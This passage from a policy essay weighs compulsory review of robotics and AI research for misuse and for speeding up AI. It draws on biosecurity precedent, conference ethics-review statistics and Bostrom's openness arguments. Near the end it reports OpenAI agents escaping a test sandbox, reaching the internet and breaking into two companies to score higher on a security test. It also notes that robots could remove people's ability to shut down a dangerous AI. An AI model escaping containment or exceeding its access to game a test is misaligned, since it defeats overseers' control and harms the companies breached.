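5. The reduction is worth more than the review costs science, safety work and poorer laboratories.
6. No later checkpoint, such as controls on hardware sales, rules on using robots or the law of war, does better.

Anyone who rejects one of the six premises has a reason to oppose compulsory review. Milder kinds of review depend on fewer premises, which matters because some are better supported by evidence than others.

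### What Righetti and Boulanin, Palma and Walia want

Righetti and Boulanin propose that professional bodies such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society and euRobotics rank robotics research by risk, much as life scientists use biosafety levels. Low-risk work would face no requirements, and medium-risk work would face some screening or gating. High-risk work would need further safeguards, and the main venues would refuse anything in the "unacceptable" category. Screeners could check papers before they appear on arXiv, at a conference or in a journal. Righetti and Boulanin leave the community to decide what belongs in each tier.

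They argue that "unilaterally or indiscriminately closing research and innovation would be a very damaging response". They ask for a change of culture more than new regulation, and warn that if roboticists do nothing, a public backlash or clumsy government rules could harm open science.

Steven Palma works at Hugging Face, the company behind the LeRobot library. In *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe*, Palma (2026) accepts that people will misuse robots but argues that "the safest future for robotics is an open one". He argues that anyone who downloads the code still needs motors, batteries, factories and expertise to turn it into a robot. Openness also lets researchers, journalists and regulators check what robots really do. Secrecy, he says, leaves these people less informed without stopping bad actors, who don't wait for permission. He worries more about a few companies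 controlling the robots in homes, farms and hospitals with software that nobody else can inspect.

Walia, the robotics researcher who wrote about the Beijing sprint, takes the most restrictive position. In the Down To Earth version of his essay, he wants governments to protect the software architecture and training pipelines behind humanoids, as they already regulate exports of certain microchips. He concedes that tracked vehicles do better on open ground, but says a humanoid in a city could climb a fire-escape ladder or drive a captured truck. He calls for an urgent international discussion but doesn't specify which programs the controls should cover.

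Palma's arguments are strongest against Walia, whose proposal could cover tools the whole field uses. They are weaker against Righetti and Boulanin, who also reject general closure and would hold back only a few releases. Palma would probably still object, because he thinks restricting information mostly hurts the people who study the problem.

### Premise 1: some releases add materially to harm

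Drones provide the best support for this premise. Armies and armed groups already fly drones with open-source autopilots, and Righetti and Boulanin write that any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from open designs and off-the-shelf parts. Nuclear and biological weapons take far more resources. Righetti and Boulanin conclude in IEEE Spectrum that harm from misused robotics research is probably more likely than harm from misused nuclear or biological research.

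One engineered pandemic could kill more people than a great many drone attacks, so the more likely harm isn't necessarily the greater one. The ease of building drone weapons also weakens the argument for reviewing new papers, since the next paper may give attackers little extra help. The record of reuse covers open software as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular new release would add a lot, as the premise requires.

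Palma's point about physical bottlenecks is a good objection for humanoids, which are expensive and hard to build, but a much weaker one for small drones, which cost a few hundred dollars. An attacker who can easily afford the hardware may lack only the software, so Palma's own reasoning implies that releasing software matters most for the cheapest machines.

A release can also help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publication helps attackers more than defenders. For both groups, they consider whether people would have got the knowledge anyway and whether those people can understand and apply it. For defenders, they also consider how many people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread.

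These factors explain why security researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, and an automatic update delivers the fix to everyone. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe group drones with locks. A drone can approach an oil facility along many paths and hit it at many points, and they saw no cheap, effective defence when they wrote in 2020.

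The table applies their factors to three kinds of robotics release. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Factor | A flaw that lets strangers take over a robot | Maintained software for flying cheap drones by camera when GPS is jammed | Code that gets a humanoid up after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are fairly easy to find | Armies probably would; small groups might not for years | Armies and robot makers probably would |
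| Can they use it? | Often at once, if the release includes attack code | Yes, with a drone from a shop | Only with an expensive robot |
| Is there a defence? | Yes, a software fix | Only in part, since jamming GPS no longer works | Attackers gain too little for this to matter yet |
| Can defenders spread it? | Yes, by automatic update | Slowly, one site at a time | As above |

Publishing the flaw probably favours defenders, at least after a warning, and publishing the humanoid code helps neither side much. Publishing the drone software helps attackers the most relative to defenders. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for a narrow class of releases, namely usable software that gives small groups a new ability on cheap hardware, but it remains unproven because nobody has documented an attack that depended on a single publication.

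Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens security in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of science, so research that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

### Premise 2: people can foresee the harm at release

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that a mousepox virus to which they had added a gene killed even many immunised mice. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014), the worry was that others could use the technique to make related viruses such as smallpox deadlier. A reviewer who knew only the project's aim could easily have missed this risk, but one who read the finished paper would have seen that the virus killed immunised mice. Premise 2 requires reviewers to foresee misuse only at this later stage,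 when it is easier.

Robotics teams can sometimes address the risk of misuse too. Kaufmann and colleagues did not need an ethics committee's approval for their drone races, because they collected no health data. They still thought about misuse, and they withheld the code for Swift, their autonomous racing drone.

General methods are harder to judge, as are general-purpose programs such as ArduPilot, whose founders didn't foresee its use against bombers. Walia adds that a robot needs the same basic abilities to carry a casualty out of a ruined building as to enter it and kill someone. Almost any reviewer can imagine the lethal use, but it is much harder to estimate how much a given release would help, and whom.

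Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the line of research a paper belongs to, because later work may remove a weakness that makes the first version look harmless. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics replied that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Researchers soon built models that could write an article to fit a given headline. A reviewer could make the same mistake by judging a drone-racing paper harmless because its drones need rectangular gates to navigate, since a later paper may do without them.

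This advice helps reviewers foresee misuse, but it also makes it harder to choose which papers to flag. If reviewers treat agile flight as one line of research, every paper in it becomes suspect, including many that add almost nothing. The practical compromise is to look one or two steps ahead, for instance by asking what a competent engineer could do with the release in six months.

### Premise 3: reviewers can pick out the dangerous releases

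Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conference receives 2,000 submissions and that 10 of them are of real concern. Reviewers catch 80% of those ten and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They flag 8 dangerous papers and about 100 harmless ones, or about 108 in all. The probability that a flagged paper is a real case is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.005}{0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 7\%$$

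where $s$ is the share of dangerous papers that reviewers catch, $b$ is the share of all submissions that are dangerous, and $f$ is the share of harmless papers they flag by mistake.

The reviewers in this example are fairly good, but most of their flags are wrong because dangerous papers are so rare. Catching all ten dangerous papers would raise the share of flags that are correct from 7% to only 9%, whereas halving the rate of mistaken flags would raise it to 14%. A conference that wants to improve its review should therefore first try to flag fewer harmless papers.

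Machine-learning conferences flag papers at roughly the rate in the example. NeurIPS sent 502 papers to ethics review in 2023, or 3.77% of submissions. NAACL, a conference on language processing, flagged 8% of main-track submissions in 2021. The flags covered every kind of ethical problem, including privacy and consent, and some were correct, so these rates aren't direct estimates of $f$.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. In the datasets and benchmarks track, reviewers flagged 81 papers and the ethics review confirmed problems in 31 (38%), of which four were severe. That rate is far better than 7%, presumably because problems with consent or privacy are much more common than dangerous releases.

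Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous papers. Luccioni and colleagues searched the submissions for words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" and found papers with clear ethical issues that the ordinary reviewers had not flagged, so the 80% in the example could easily be too high.

Biology journals, which look specifically for security risks, flag far fewer papers. Rappert reports that three of 16,000 sampled manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals went to extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. At either rate, an annual robotics conference with 2,000 submissions would flag fewer than one paper a year on average.

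The counts may be low because very little biology is dangerous, but Rappert suspects that the way people do these assessments also keeps them low. The United States put billions of dollars more into biodefence after 2001, much of it into civilian research of the kind most likely to raise concern, yet reviewers still found almost nothing of concern. Under the framework that the American biosecurity board proposed in 2007, lead scientists would make the first assessment of their own projects. The low counts show that a security review need not burden many authors, but not that it finds the right papers.

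A narrow trigger would change the robotics example considerably. Suppose the conference checks for misuse only in papers on autonomous targeting, where software selects and follows a target without a person, or on swarms that could attack together. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 40 submissions fit this description, including 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. With the same error rates, reviewers would flag 4 dangerous papers and about 2 harmless ones.

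The conference could also keep the broad review but send the 108 flagged papers to specialists. Suppose the specialists confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 10% of the others.

| Design (all numbers invented and rounded) | Papers read for misuse | Papers flagged at the end | Real cases among them | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad review | 2,000 | 108 | 8 | 2 |
| Broad review, then specialists | 2,000, then 108 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
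| Narrow trigger | 40 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The narrow trigger exempts nearly all researchers from review but misses more than half of the dangerous papers. It would miss the earlier example of a drone that navigates by camera, because the software neither chooses targets nor coordinates a swarm. Researchers could also avoid review by describing target tracking as wildlife filming, sometimes honestly. A trigger based on what the software can do would be harder to avoid than one based on its stated purpose.

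Adding specialists seems better, if a conference can find them. The calculation assumes that they make different mistakes from the first reviewers, but they may not, since an alarming video can mislead both groups. Recruitment is also difficult. In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed. Submissions there grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and this growth makes review results noisier, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). With that many submissions, a 5% rate of mistaken flags would mean more than 1,000 papers flagged by mistake.

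A hundred mistaken flags would be a tolerable nuisance if each only led an editor to send the authors two questions, but unacceptable if each led the conference to block a paper. On the present evidence, premise 3 supports a first screening that picks out papers for a closer look, but not letting ordinary reviewers block papers for possible misuse.

### Premise 4: withholding reduces the harm

Swift is evidence against this premise. Although its makers withheld the code, other specialists, including Bahnam and colleagues, matched its performance within about two years. The drone-racing paper *On Your Own* also came with data on how expert human pilots fly.

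Withholding research may delay less skilled groups even if it makes no difference to a leading laboratory. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. These people gain most from publication. Nobody has measured how long withholding would delay them in robotics.

Each part of a release helps different people. A new scientific insight helps the most capable groups, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and model weights help those who can't afford the training. Swift trained so quickly that anyone with the full code and a similar drone could have produced new weights in an afternoon, so withholding only the weights would have done little to prevent misuse. For a large general robot model, the weights are the part that a small group couldn't replace.

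A common objection is that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten laboratories will soon finish the same swarm software, a month apart. Each can truthfully say that withholding its own version would delay misusers by a month at most. All ten therefore publish, even if all ten would rather keep the software private.

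Their advice is right for a rule that binds all ten laboratories. It is less convincing for one laboratory acting alone, which may give up the credit for its work and delay the result's release by only a month. A major conference could bind many groups in many countries, but only for work they want to present there. A government can bind everyone within its own borders, but only there. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for a single laboratory and for any field in which several countries are equally advanced, as they are in humanoids and drones.

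Palma objects that secrecy leaves defenders uninformed. This objection is serious only if defenders need what is withheld. To prepare for drones that jamming can't stop, a power station's guards need to know that such drones exist, how fast they fly and roughly what they cost. They can learn this from a paper or a video and have little use for the code. Researchers who build counter-drone equipment might need the code, but a laboratory could share it with them under gated access. Publication may also add little warning, since power station guards have already heard of armed drones.

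### Premise 5: the gain exceeds the cost

The error rates from the broad review show what this premise requires. Let $T$ be the number of dangerous releases that reviewers catch, $F$ the number of harmless ones they flag, $H$ the harm that a dangerous release would add, $w$ the share of this harm that withholding prevents, and $c$ the cost of one mistaken flag. Leaving aside the reviewers' own time and the lost benefits of the papers they rightly hold back, review pays if

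$$T\,w\,H > F\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad w\,H > \frac{F}{T}\,c$$

For the broad review, $F/T$ is about 12, so the harm prevented by catching one dangerous release has to outweigh the harm done by 12 mistaken flags. For the narrow trigger, the ratio is less than one half.

If a mistaken flag takes up an afternoon of the authors' time and delays the paper by two weeks, $c$ is small, and stopping even one serious attack would outweigh many such mistakes. But $c$ is much larger if the authors have to withhold harmless code for good, because other laboratories then can't repeat or build on the work. The same review can therefore pass or fail this test depending on how much it restricts a paper before anyone has confirmed the danger.

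Palma describes several harms of closure that this formula leaves out. He compares a closed robotics paper to a press release, because outsiders can't confirm the result. Universities would fall further behind companies until they could no longer properly evaluate the systems they teach about. Courts and regulators would have to rely on manufacturers' reports about themselves. Robots also collect private information, such as the floor plan a vacuum cleaner maps or the conversations a kitchen assistant picks up, and the owners of closed robots can't check where it goes. If a company's central service fails, every robot that depends on it may stop.

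These harms affect safety as well as science, and they are a strong reason not to control the field's common tools. Walia himself works with ROS 2 and the simulator Gazebo. Restricting tools like these would burden many harmless users to hinder a few others, who could keep the copies they already have. Microchips are easier to control because a buyer needs a new physical chip each time.

The same drawbacks are much smaller if reviewers withhold parts of only a handful of releases a year. Palma could still argue that a small review process would grow, or that it would favour rich organisations. A company can have lawyers fill in the forms, whereas two students who have built a $5,000 humanoid might give up. A company that never publishes its models wouldn't face review, so a heavy process for open releases would reward the secrecy that Palma fears. Review should therefore be quick and free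 for small teams, and authors should hear nothing more unless someone finds a specific reason for concern.

### Premise 6: no later checkpoint does better

Palma would control access to the physical materials needed for misuse. In biology, he considers screening and logging orders for synthetic DNA more effective than restricting publications. Someone misusing robotics research also needs a robot, so governments could require sellers of humanoids or large drones to check their buyers.

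Hardware controls could work for humanoids, which few companies make, and for surgical robots. They would work badly for small drones, because the parts are ordinary consumer goods and almost all buyers are harmless. Drone software, which has the worst balance in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, is therefore also where hardware controls are weakest. This is probably the best argument for reviewing drone software but not humanoid research.

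Rules on where people may fly drones stop careless people, but an aviation fine won't deter someone who plans a murder. Armies are subject to the law of war. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and agreed on some general principles in 2019, but Righetti and Boulanin note that they are still widely divided about what to forbid. These talks are slow, but they are a more promising way to restrain armies than reviewing papers, since armies with good engineers have the least need of published code. Armed groups that attack civilians ignore the law of war, so delaying their access to the software might help more than delaying an army's.

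The premise as stated is also stronger than it needs to be. An inexpensive review only has to add enough protection to justify its cost, even if later checkpoints work better. If review is expensive, it should also do more good than spending the same money on those checkpoints. Drone detection at a power station, for example, helps against any drone that flies there, including one running ten-year-old software, while withholding a paper helps against one new capability for a limited time.

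### Five designs and the premises they need

Every design depends on premise 1, because looking for dangerous releases is pointless if none exist. The designs differ in how many other premises they depend on.

| Design | What it relies on most | What it can largely do without |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment by the authors | Authors foresee the harm (2) and act on it | Accurate reviewers (3); proof that it beats other measures (6) |
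| Laboratory board | Foresight (2); restraint by one laboratory reduces harm (4) | Picking a few papers out of thousands (3); proof that it beats other measures (6) |
| Venue panel | Accurate reviewers (3); the code is not yet public (4) | Proof that it beats other measures (6) |
| Funder's check at the grant stage | Foresight before the work begins (2) | Accurate reviewers (3), if it only advises; withholding (4), if it can change the project |
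| State licence | All six premises | Nothing |

Self-assessment requires the fewest resources, but it isn't strictly a safety review because no outsider is involved. Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that authors often notice a danger without doing much about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 57% acknowledged dual use, but only 15% reported concrete countermeasures, or 33% if general advice on defence is included. Code was missing from 43% of the papers, and some authors may have withheld it for security reasons without saying so. Self-assessment is still useful as the first step in a stronger review process.

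A laboratory board can examine the code and weights before anyone posts them, which a conference usually can't. It might see a dozen projects a year and can talk to the people who built them, whereas a conference may have to find ten dangerous papers among 2,000 by strangers. But the board's members work for an institution that wants to publish, and many small groups have no board. A board's decisions also bind only its own laboratory, so the objection that others will publish still fully applies. The board can partly answer this by asking the team to spend time on defences. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest releasing defensive tools and advice ahead of the rest. These would remain useful even if another group published the part that enables attacks.

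A venue panel reaches more authors but sees the work late, often after the preprint and code are public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where reviewers flagged 2,498 for ethics review between 2022 and 2026. They traced 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later made public by their authors in a new version, and compared the two versions by hand. In 217 cases, they found no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, showed a relevant change to the methods or to procedures such as consent, data access or release.

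Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so reviewers at the next conference might never learn of it. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any concerns that earlier reviewers flagged.

That result doesn't show that venue panels are useless, because the comparison covers papers that failed to get in, and a panel has most influence over a paper the conference is about to accept. The comparison also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and most flags had nothing to do with weapons. Still, a team that dislikes a panel's advice can publish elsewhere, and a robotics panel would have the same problem unless the main conferences shared their findings.

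A funder can review a project's risks before anyone has built anything. One AI institute at Stanford University releases grant money only after applicants complete an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants describe the main risks to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science discusses the plan with them. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals and dual use was among its most common concerns. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

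These are the researchers' own opinions, and nobody measured whether the projects caused less harm. The panel mostly advises, and the funding programme makes the final decision. The panel's mistakes therefore have minor consequences, so it can work with weaker evidence for premise 3 than a body that blocks papers. It can also suggest a different project or a partner who works on defence, so it doesn't depend entirely on withholding.

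The applicants' incentives are a weakness. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders tend to ask about public benefit on their forms, and that applicants have little reason to volunteer the harms. The Stanford panel therefore requires applicants to state the risks, then adds others it identifies. A second check by the laboratory's board before release could catch unexpected results like the mousepox one.

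Only a state licence could cover everyone in a country, including companies and people who post code without submitting a paper. Officials might also have intelligence on which groups are seeking which capabilities. Walia's proposal comes closest to such a licence. Licensing would be a large change in the United States, where a 1985 presidential directive lets researchers publish fundamental research freely unless the government classifies it. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, this leaves officials no intermediate option, such as redaction, unless they invoke export controls. Biology editors who received worrying papers have almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety.

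A licensing requirement would need good evidence for every premise, because officials could forbid harmless work and authors couldn't publish it elsewhere. That evidence doesn't exist for robotics research in general. Nobody knows how accurately officials would choose what to forbid, and foreign laboratories could publish the same methods. A government could make a better case for licensing a few finished products, such as ready-to-run software that lets one person send a swarm of cheap drones at a target. For nearly everything else, a funder could require laboratories to have a board that reviews only work meeting narrow criteria, which would provide much of the possible benefit with a small fraction of the burden.

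## The case for reviewing research because it speeds up AI

The other reason for reviewing research is that published advances might bring powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, even if nobody misuses them. This argument depends on four claims: publication speeds up the field, the extra speed does more harm than good, reviewers can tell capability research from safety research, and other laboratories don't make up for those that hold back.

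Someone who wants research reviewed because it speeds up AI has to defend four claims: publication speeds up the field, the extra speed does more harm than good, reviewers can tell capability research from safety research, and other laboratories don't make up for those that hold back.

Some arithmetic shows what the first two claims require. Let $T_c$ be the number of years until someone builds powerful AI, and $T_s$ the number of years until researchers can reliably control it. If control takes longer, there is a dangerous gap of

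$$g = T_s - T_c$$

Suppose more openness brings powerful AI forward by $a$ years and the means to control it forward by $b$ years. The gap between the two then grows by $a - b$, so openness widens the gap only if it speeds up capability research more than safety research. Hypothetically, if powerful AI is 10 years away and the means to control it are 12 years away, the gap is two years. If openness cuts these times to 9 and 11.5 years, the gap grows to two and a half years.

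### How much publication speeds up AI

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects the immediate effect of releasing code and methods to be positive but small, because so much is already public. The longer-term effect is harder to predict, because companies pay for research partly because they can profit from keeping the results. A rule that forced them to share everything might reduce their spending, so he can't say whether it would speed up AI or slow it down. A single laboratory that chooses to be more open probably does speed it up.

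The same reasoning creates a problem for compulsory review. If review kept more research private, companies would have a longer lead from each discovery and might spend more on finding the next. Universities, which rely on each other's papers, would probably slow down. Overall, progress could speed up or slow down, and Bostrom expects small changes in openness to affect the pace modestly at most.

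A few papers, however, have mattered far more than average. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, who could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now. Keeping the design secret might have delayed language models by months or years. But the paper was mainly about machine translation, so a reviewer in 2017 would have needed unusual foresight to hold it back.

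### Speed and the chance to pause

Bostrom's main worry about speed is that it leaves less time to solve the control problem of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend. He also gives a reason to expect $a$ to be larger than $b$. Safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would help them less than it helps everyone else.

However, outsiders can check a system's safety only if they know something about the system. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a system that can't do its job fails visibly. Outside critics might therefore help safety research more than capability research, which would make $b$ larger.

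Faster progress also has benefits. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept some extra risk to get powerful AI, and the medicine it could bring, sooner. Faster progress might also reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war. Bostrom ends up treating speed as a fairly weak consideration.

He worries more about how close the race is. If making an otherwise finished system safe takes six more months, a developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, while one with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival. Open publication shortens leads because it gives everyone the same algorithms. It could therefore do harm even if the first powerful system arrived no sooner.

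But closing research helps the largest groups. In a simple model that Bostrom offers, building powerful AI takes $k$ key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of $r$ per year. The chance that a group of $n$ researchers finds all of them within $y$ years is

$$P = \left(1 - e^{-rny}\right)^{k}$$

Take $r = 0.05$ and $y = 2$. If only one idea is missing, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding it and a group of ten has a 63% chance, 6.6 times as high. If each has to find three ideas without help, the group's chance is about 290 times as high. Publishing two of the three would bring the ratio back to 6.6. Someone who fears a close race might welcome the larger ratio, while someone like Palma, who fears that a few companies will control the technology, would not. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, notes that people who work on AI safety disagree about this.

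Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques and goals, but has more doubts about sharing source code and scientific results. Openness about capabilities, which a robot video provides, helps governments and the public prepare. However, he cites a model in which developers take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got, even if they learn nothing technical.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

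A reviewer who wants to slow capability research without slowing safety research has to separate the two, but the same paper often contains both. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls capability gains that are a side effect of safety work "capabilities externalities". For example, researchers trained language models on people's preferences, partly to teach them human values. But people prefer clever answers, so this training can also make the models more capable. Work on truthfulness has the same problem, since one way to reduce a model's false statements is to improve its knowledge.

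As a remedy, they propose that researchers report how much a method improves both a safety measure and general capability, such as scores in Atari video games or accuracy in labelling a standard set of photographs. They tried this on anomaly detection, the task of identifying inputs unlike anything a model was trained on. More accurate models tended to be better at this, but some methods improved detection without raising accuracy much. Research can therefore improve safety with little gain in general capability, at least in some cases.

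Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their paper to help safety researchers choose and assess projects. They don't consider capability gains bad in themselves, and they warn against setting safety and capabilities research against each other. So using their test to block papers would go well beyond what they propose.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also respond to researchers who say they must advance capabilities to study the safety of more capable systems. They argue that plenty of people already work on capabilities, and that safety researchers can use the results later. This works only if capabilities researchers keep sharing their results. A review that stopped them from sharing would leave safety researchers outside the big companies with older systems to study.

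The push-recovery policy for the H1-2 humanoid makes the robot both safer to stand next to and more capable. Yet it would probably pass the Atari test easily. Its reward depends on the robot's height and foot positions, which have no equivalent in a video game, so the method could hardly raise the score. A new learning algorithm tested on the same robot might raise the score a lot. The test would miss a method that improved language models without helping at Atari, but a laboratory could run it in days, and it would clear a large share of robotics papers.

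### Holding back alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Like the ten laboratories with the same swarm software, the companies might all prefer to hold back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described their situation this way in a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They write that society may need a way to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints much of the statement. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and three co-founders of Anthropic, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders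 urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

Companies have since paused or delayed training for short periods. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that it later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents. Pauses of a few weeks don't show that any company could sustain one of several years.

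A company that pauses training falls behind its rivals, but one that stops publishing keeps its discoveries from them and loses mainly reputation and some appeal to recruits. University researchers have more to lose, because their careers depend on publishing and someone else may get the credit if they wait. A publication review would therefore burden frontier companies least, although they have the most influence on how fast AI advances.

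### Why secrecy is weak evidence of caution

Since withholding research pays, the fact that a company does it reveals little about whether it is worried about safety. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{caution} \mid \text{secrecy})}{P(\text{commerce} \mid \text{secrecy})} = \frac{P(\text{secrecy} \mid \text{caution})}{P(\text{secrecy} \mid \text{commerce})} \times \frac{P(\text{caution})}{P(\text{commerce})}$$

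The first fraction on the right compares how likely a cautious company and a purely commercial one are to keep research secret. If both are equally likely, the fraction is 1, and secrecy gives an outsider no reason to change their mind.

Google DeepMind is the best-known case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its internal review of papers and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot adds that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

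The reported motive was commercial. Fortune (2026) writes that DeepMind wanted to keep competitors from benefiting. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the laboratory held back work in which Google's models did badly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A laboratory that mainly feared faster progress would have little reason to hide a poor test result. It might hide a weakness that attackers could exploit, so the pattern isn't conclusive, but it fits a commercial motive better than a concern for safety.

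Secrecy may still slow the field, whatever the motive. The head of the start-up Iris.ai told The Next Web that DeepMind's stricter publication rules would stifle innovation, which is roughly what supporters of the acceleration argument want. But researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Fortune, citing the research firm Zeki, reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

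Caution is easier to recognise when it requires giving something up. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. Even this example is ambiguous. Thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. The university team behind Swift probably gave up more by withholding its code, because it had less to gain commercially, but its stated worry was misuse, not the pace of AI.

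### Whether the argument reaches robotics

The best reason to include robotics is that its learning methods aren't specific to robots. Bostrom points out that people find reinforcement learning exciting because it aims at solutions that work across many tasks. The algorithm that trained Swift wasn't invented for drones, and developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models. If a team working on a humanoid finds a much better way to learn from trial and error, the improvement could end up in the most advanced general systems.

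Robots could also let AI act in the physical world without human help. A system that runs only on computers depends on people to keep the power on, replace broken servers and make new chips, and people could refuse to do this if the system became dangerous. Large numbers of capable robots would weaken that protection. This is a long way off, since humanoids still struggle with basic warehouse work, but it may still concern people who think in decades.

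However, robotics may be limited more by resources than by algorithms. Bostrom expects that once everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between developers will come from computing power and data. Robot developers also need motors, batteries and machines that survive a fall. If so, withholding one more paper on walking would barely slow them down. A reviewer concerned about speed should then look first at very large shared datasets, such as the 100,000 hours of video that NVIDIA published, while one concerned about misuse would start with drone software.

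Most robot control also seems to add little to general AI. Swift's small neural network can only fly one kind of drone around a track. Robotics often borrows from general AI instead, as when Google builds its robot models on Gemini, its general model. The risk of speeding up AI is therefore a good reason to review only a few robotics papers, mainly those that present a new general learning algorithm, and perhaps the largest data releases.

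### Four points at which review can happen

Review can happen before a developer trains a system, lets its own staff use it, or releases it to customers, or before anyone publishes how it works.

| Point of review | What reviewers can still prevent | What they don't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, or before more of it | The new capability itself | What the system will be able to do |
| Before internal use | Harm that the system does while staff use it | How it behaves on long, real tasks |
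| Before deployment | Use by customers, or a download of the weights | What strangers will do with it |
| Before publication | The spread of the method, code or data | Who will build on it, and how |

Companies' safety policies usually call for tests during training and both before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts making a model's weights public as a form of deployment. On that definition, a check before deployment would cover the release of a robot model's weights, but not a paper that explains how to train the model.

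If the goal is to slow AI progress, publication is a late point to intervene, because by then the developer already has the new capability and review can only slow down other people. If the danger is a system that its own developer can't control, that danger may begin well before publication. Axios describes a case that didn't depend on a published paper, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies to score higher on a security test.

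Tests before internal use can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long tasks ran into failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

### What the companies proposed in 2026

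The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't call for a stop or a pause. Their request is about how fast companies develop AI, not what researchers may publish.

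Someone can want to pace development without having to support closing research. In its statement on the letter, which thezvi also reprints, OpenAI said it hoped to work on these tools with the open-source community and other laboratories. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it has never advocated a ban on models with public weights, though it did not sign an open letter defending such models that summer.

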